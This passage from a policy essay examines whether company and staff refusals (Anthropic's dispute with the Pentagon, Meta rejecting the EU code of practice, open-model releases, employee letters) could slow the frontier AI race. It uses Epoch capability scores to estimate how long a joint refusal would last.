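| Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro | 19 February | 155.1 | About two weeks |
| xAI's Grok 4.3 Beta | 17 April | 148.9 | About six months |
| Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open model | 27 January | 148.4 | About six months |

The first three models are too close to rank with confidence. OpenAI and Anthropic had released equally capable models on the same day, three weeks before the dispute came to a head, so the Pentagon did not have to wait for a competitor to match Claude.

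Switching took longer, and the department gave itself until 30 September, seven months after Trump's order, to end all work with Anthropic. CNBC, as quoted by Freedom Bunker, reported that the military used Claude to support operations in the Iran war after the talks collapsed. If Anthropic had cut off access in February, it might have disrupted the military for months. Amodei instead promised to keep Claude available during a handover, which made the refusal easier to defend but much less able to delay anything.

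The refusal may have had more influence on the terms of the replacement agreement. OpenAI said its agreement also excluded domestic mass surveillance and kept humans responsible for the use of force, and it added more explicit wording on surveillance a few days later, after public criticism. Critics doubted that these terms added much to existing law and policy. If the terms do restrict the Pentagon, the refusal didn't slow military AI but did make its use slightly more careful. Outsiders can't tell whether they do, because the uses in question would be classified.

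The cost to Anthropic is also disputed. The company claims it lost billions of dollars of business, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, a Romanian report based on Reuters and Al Jazeera. But in an April order excerpted by The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), an American legal blog, the appeals judges cited some evidence that refusing had benefited the company financially. On 19 November Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in the largest stock market listing to date. A developer with millions of other customers can evidently survive losing the Pentagon, but Anthropic's growth gives it more money to spend on the AI race.

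### Mistral's independence

Mistral, founded in Paris in 2023, is the developer European governments most often present as an alternative to American and Chinese AI. It offers models that customers can run on their own machines, which protects them from a cutoff like the June 2026 suspension of Anthropic's models.

Mistral is less independent than its customers might hope. American investors such as Andreessen Horowitz and General Catalyst paid for much of its early growth, and Nvidia and Microsoft have also invested. Its ownership became more European in September 2025, when ASML invested €1.3 billion and became the largest shareholder. But the data centre Mistral announced that year was to start with 18,000 Nvidia chips, and the US government decides who may buy those. Those 18,000 are also only 0.6% of the three million chips that Anton Leicht thinks a new frontier programme would need.

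Mistral is better described as a European supplier than a neutral one. It builds AI for drones and other weapons systems with the German defence company Helsing, and in January 2026 the French armed forces ministry announced an agreement to use its models.

If Mistral refused to sell to either superpower, neither would lose much, because both have stronger models at home. Mistral can make European governments harder to coerce, but it could affect the pace of the race only by getting close to the frontier, which would make it another competitor.

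### Open models reach both sides

A developer that publishes a model for anyone to download treats the two blocs more equally than any government in either bloc does. An open release is like a neutral state letting its firms sell arms to both sides without restriction.

Companies that publish their models have tried to keep some control through licences. Meta's terms for its Llama models prohibited military use, but in November 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to the Chinese army had adapted an early Llama model for military intelligence. Meta replied that a single outdated model hardly mattered to a country investing as much as China. Meta can change the terms itself, and a few days later it made an exception for American defence agencies and their contractors.

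Open models could make the race safer or more dangerous. They leave the leader less time for precautions, because a competitor that has fallen behind can start from a free model only months behind the frontier. They also make winning less valuable if everyone can have the same abilities six months later. Which effect matters more depends on whether the first superintelligence would settle the contest before anyone could copy it, since a free model six months later would then be of little use to the loser.

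Publishing a model doesn't free its developer from government control either. Most of the strongest open models in Epoch's 2026 data are Chinese, including the GLM, Kimi and DeepSeek series, and the Chinese government could block the release of new versions abroad. Downloading a model also doesn't give anyone the chips to run it for millions of people, so a developer that offers its model to everyone equally still gives the most help to those who already have large data centres.

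### Nvidia buys Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs the main website where developers share open models. Its founders are French, its headquarters are in New York, and the site carries American, Chinese and European models. It has always had to follow American sanctions and export law, even though it looked like neutral infrastructure, and users in mainland China have been unable to reach it directly since 2023.

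In September 2026 Nvidia agreed to buy the company for $12.93 billion and promised to leave it open, as The Next Web reported. Nvidia has a commercial reason to keep that promise, because people who download models need chips to run them. But Nvidia also needs export licences from Washington, so officials who wanted Chinese models off the site would now have a more effective threat.

Even then, removing files would do little to stop either side. Alibaba runs a similar site, ModelScope, and anyone can copy an open model to another server. The sale matters more to small developers and researchers in unaligned countries, who rely on one well-known place to find and compare models.

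### Refusing the European code

Anthropic turned down the Pentagon's terms to keep safeguards in place, whereas Meta refused in July 2025 to accept safeguards that others had agreed to. These were part of the European Commission's newly published voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models. The code's safety chapter calls for developers of the most capable models to assess severe risks, arrange outside evaluation and report serious incidents. Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, said that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the EU's AI Act, and that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI".

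Some of his objection was reasonable, since the code also covers copyright and documentation, which have little to do with catastrophic risk. But Meta signed none of the code, even though a company could sign the safety chapter alone, as Musk's xAI did.

The AI Act binds Meta in Europe whether or not it signs the code, so its refusal did not create the kind of haven MIRI fears. Meta mainly gave up an easier way to prove that it complies.

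Such a refusal would do more damage if it came from a company close to the lead. Meta's Muse Spark, released in April 2026, scored 154.6 on Epoch's index, about three months behind OpenAI's best model at the time. Suppose the code's safety work adds a month to each release. A competitor three months behind could make up a third of the gap by skipping that work, and the leader might then be tempted to cut its own testing. There is no sign that Meta has had this effect.

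### The call for a slower pace

On 12 September 2026 Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay that called for outside evaluators inside the laboratories, coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and cooperation between governments. Anthropic committed to having such evaluators without waiting for anyone else.

Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that frontier AI development needed pacing and promised to match the commitment on evaluators, according to the Indian news agency ANI. Musk posted that Amodei was right. But ETV Bharat reported on 15 September that Mark Zuckerberg had implied an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, pointing out that Meta had delayed one of its Muse models over safety and security concerns.

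Zuckerberg's example shows that a company can slow down for its own reasons. Such a delay doesn't replace an agreement, because the company cannot count on its competitors to wait. Altman's promise is therefore useful, although evaluators burden a company much less than slower training would. Neither he nor Musk offered in these replies to limit how fast his company trains new models.

American antitrust law may also hinder an agreement on pace, because it generally forbids competitors to agree to restrict output. A shared safety test is easier to defend than a shared release schedule. Congress could exempt an agreement on pace or impose one by law, but the companies would then be following government policy rather than refusing on their own.

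### What several companies could hold back

A joint refusal lasts until the best developer outside the group catches up. The table applies this to the scores Epoch published in June 2026, when OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro led with 161.3. Newer models have since changed the ranking. Converting score gaps to time again assumes 14 points a year.

| Companies that refuse | Best remaining model | Score | Delay |
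|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 | 161.0 | About a week |
| OpenAI and Anthropic | Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro | 155.1 | 5 months |
| OpenAI, Anthropic and Google | Meta's Muse Spark | 154.6 | 6 months |
| OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta | Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max | 153.2 | 7 months |
| The same four, for a buyer that rules out Chinese models | xAI's Grok 4.3 Beta | 148.9 | 11 months |

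Adding the second company to a pact yields the largest gain. A pact between OpenAI and Anthropic would have gained about five months. Including Google and Meta would have added less than two more, for a total of about seven, because the developers behind the two leaders are close to one another. In a general slowdown, the participants could stop advancing for roughly as long as these figures before someone overtook them. The followers might take longer if they depend on the leaders' published ideas and model outputs, or less time if they hired the leaders' impatient researchers.

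A Chinese company would be the first to overtake the larger group, and Washington would probably step in before that happened. A joint refusal to serve the Pentagon would also be fragile, because the government could threaten every participant with the supply chain label or the Defense Production Act, although no one has tested whether that act could force a company to retrain a model. Companies can hold back together for longer if their governments approve, and for longer still if Chinese developers also hold back.

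### When staff refuse

An AI company can replace a lost contract more easily than lost researchers. MIRI estimates that perhaps a few hundred people are critical to frontier development. If so, a fairly small group could slow a company down. In November 2023, more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave after the board dismissed Altman, and he was back within five days. But Microsoft had offered them jobs, and they wanted the company to carry on as before. Staff who left to slow AI would give up valuable shares and have no such offer.

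The 2018 protest at Google changed the company's decision but not the Pentagon's. In February 2026 hundreds of employees at Google and OpenAI signed an open letter asking their companies to hold to the same two limits as Anthropic. This was a better approach because it tried to get the companies likely to replace Anthropic to refuse as well. OpenAI made its agreement with the Pentagon anyway. Signing a letter is a much weaker form of pressure than refusing to work, and few of the signatories are known to have resigned.

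Physicists faced the same difficulty in early 1939, when Leo Szilard asked colleagues in the United States, Britain and France to keep their results on nuclear chain reactions from Germany. The proposed agreement failed because one capable group, Frédéric Joliot-Curie's in Paris, declined. The group published in April, and within days German scientists had told their government that a weapon might be possible.

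Biologists had more success in 1974, when Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked researchers everywhere to postpone certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. Researchers appear to have complied until participants at a conference in Asilomar, California, agreed on safety rules the following February. Few laboratories could do the work, most depended on public money, and the pause covered only a few experiments for a limited time. AI companies have investors and military customers waiting for their results, so they are more likely to agree to briefly pause one dangerous kind of training than to slow down all their work.
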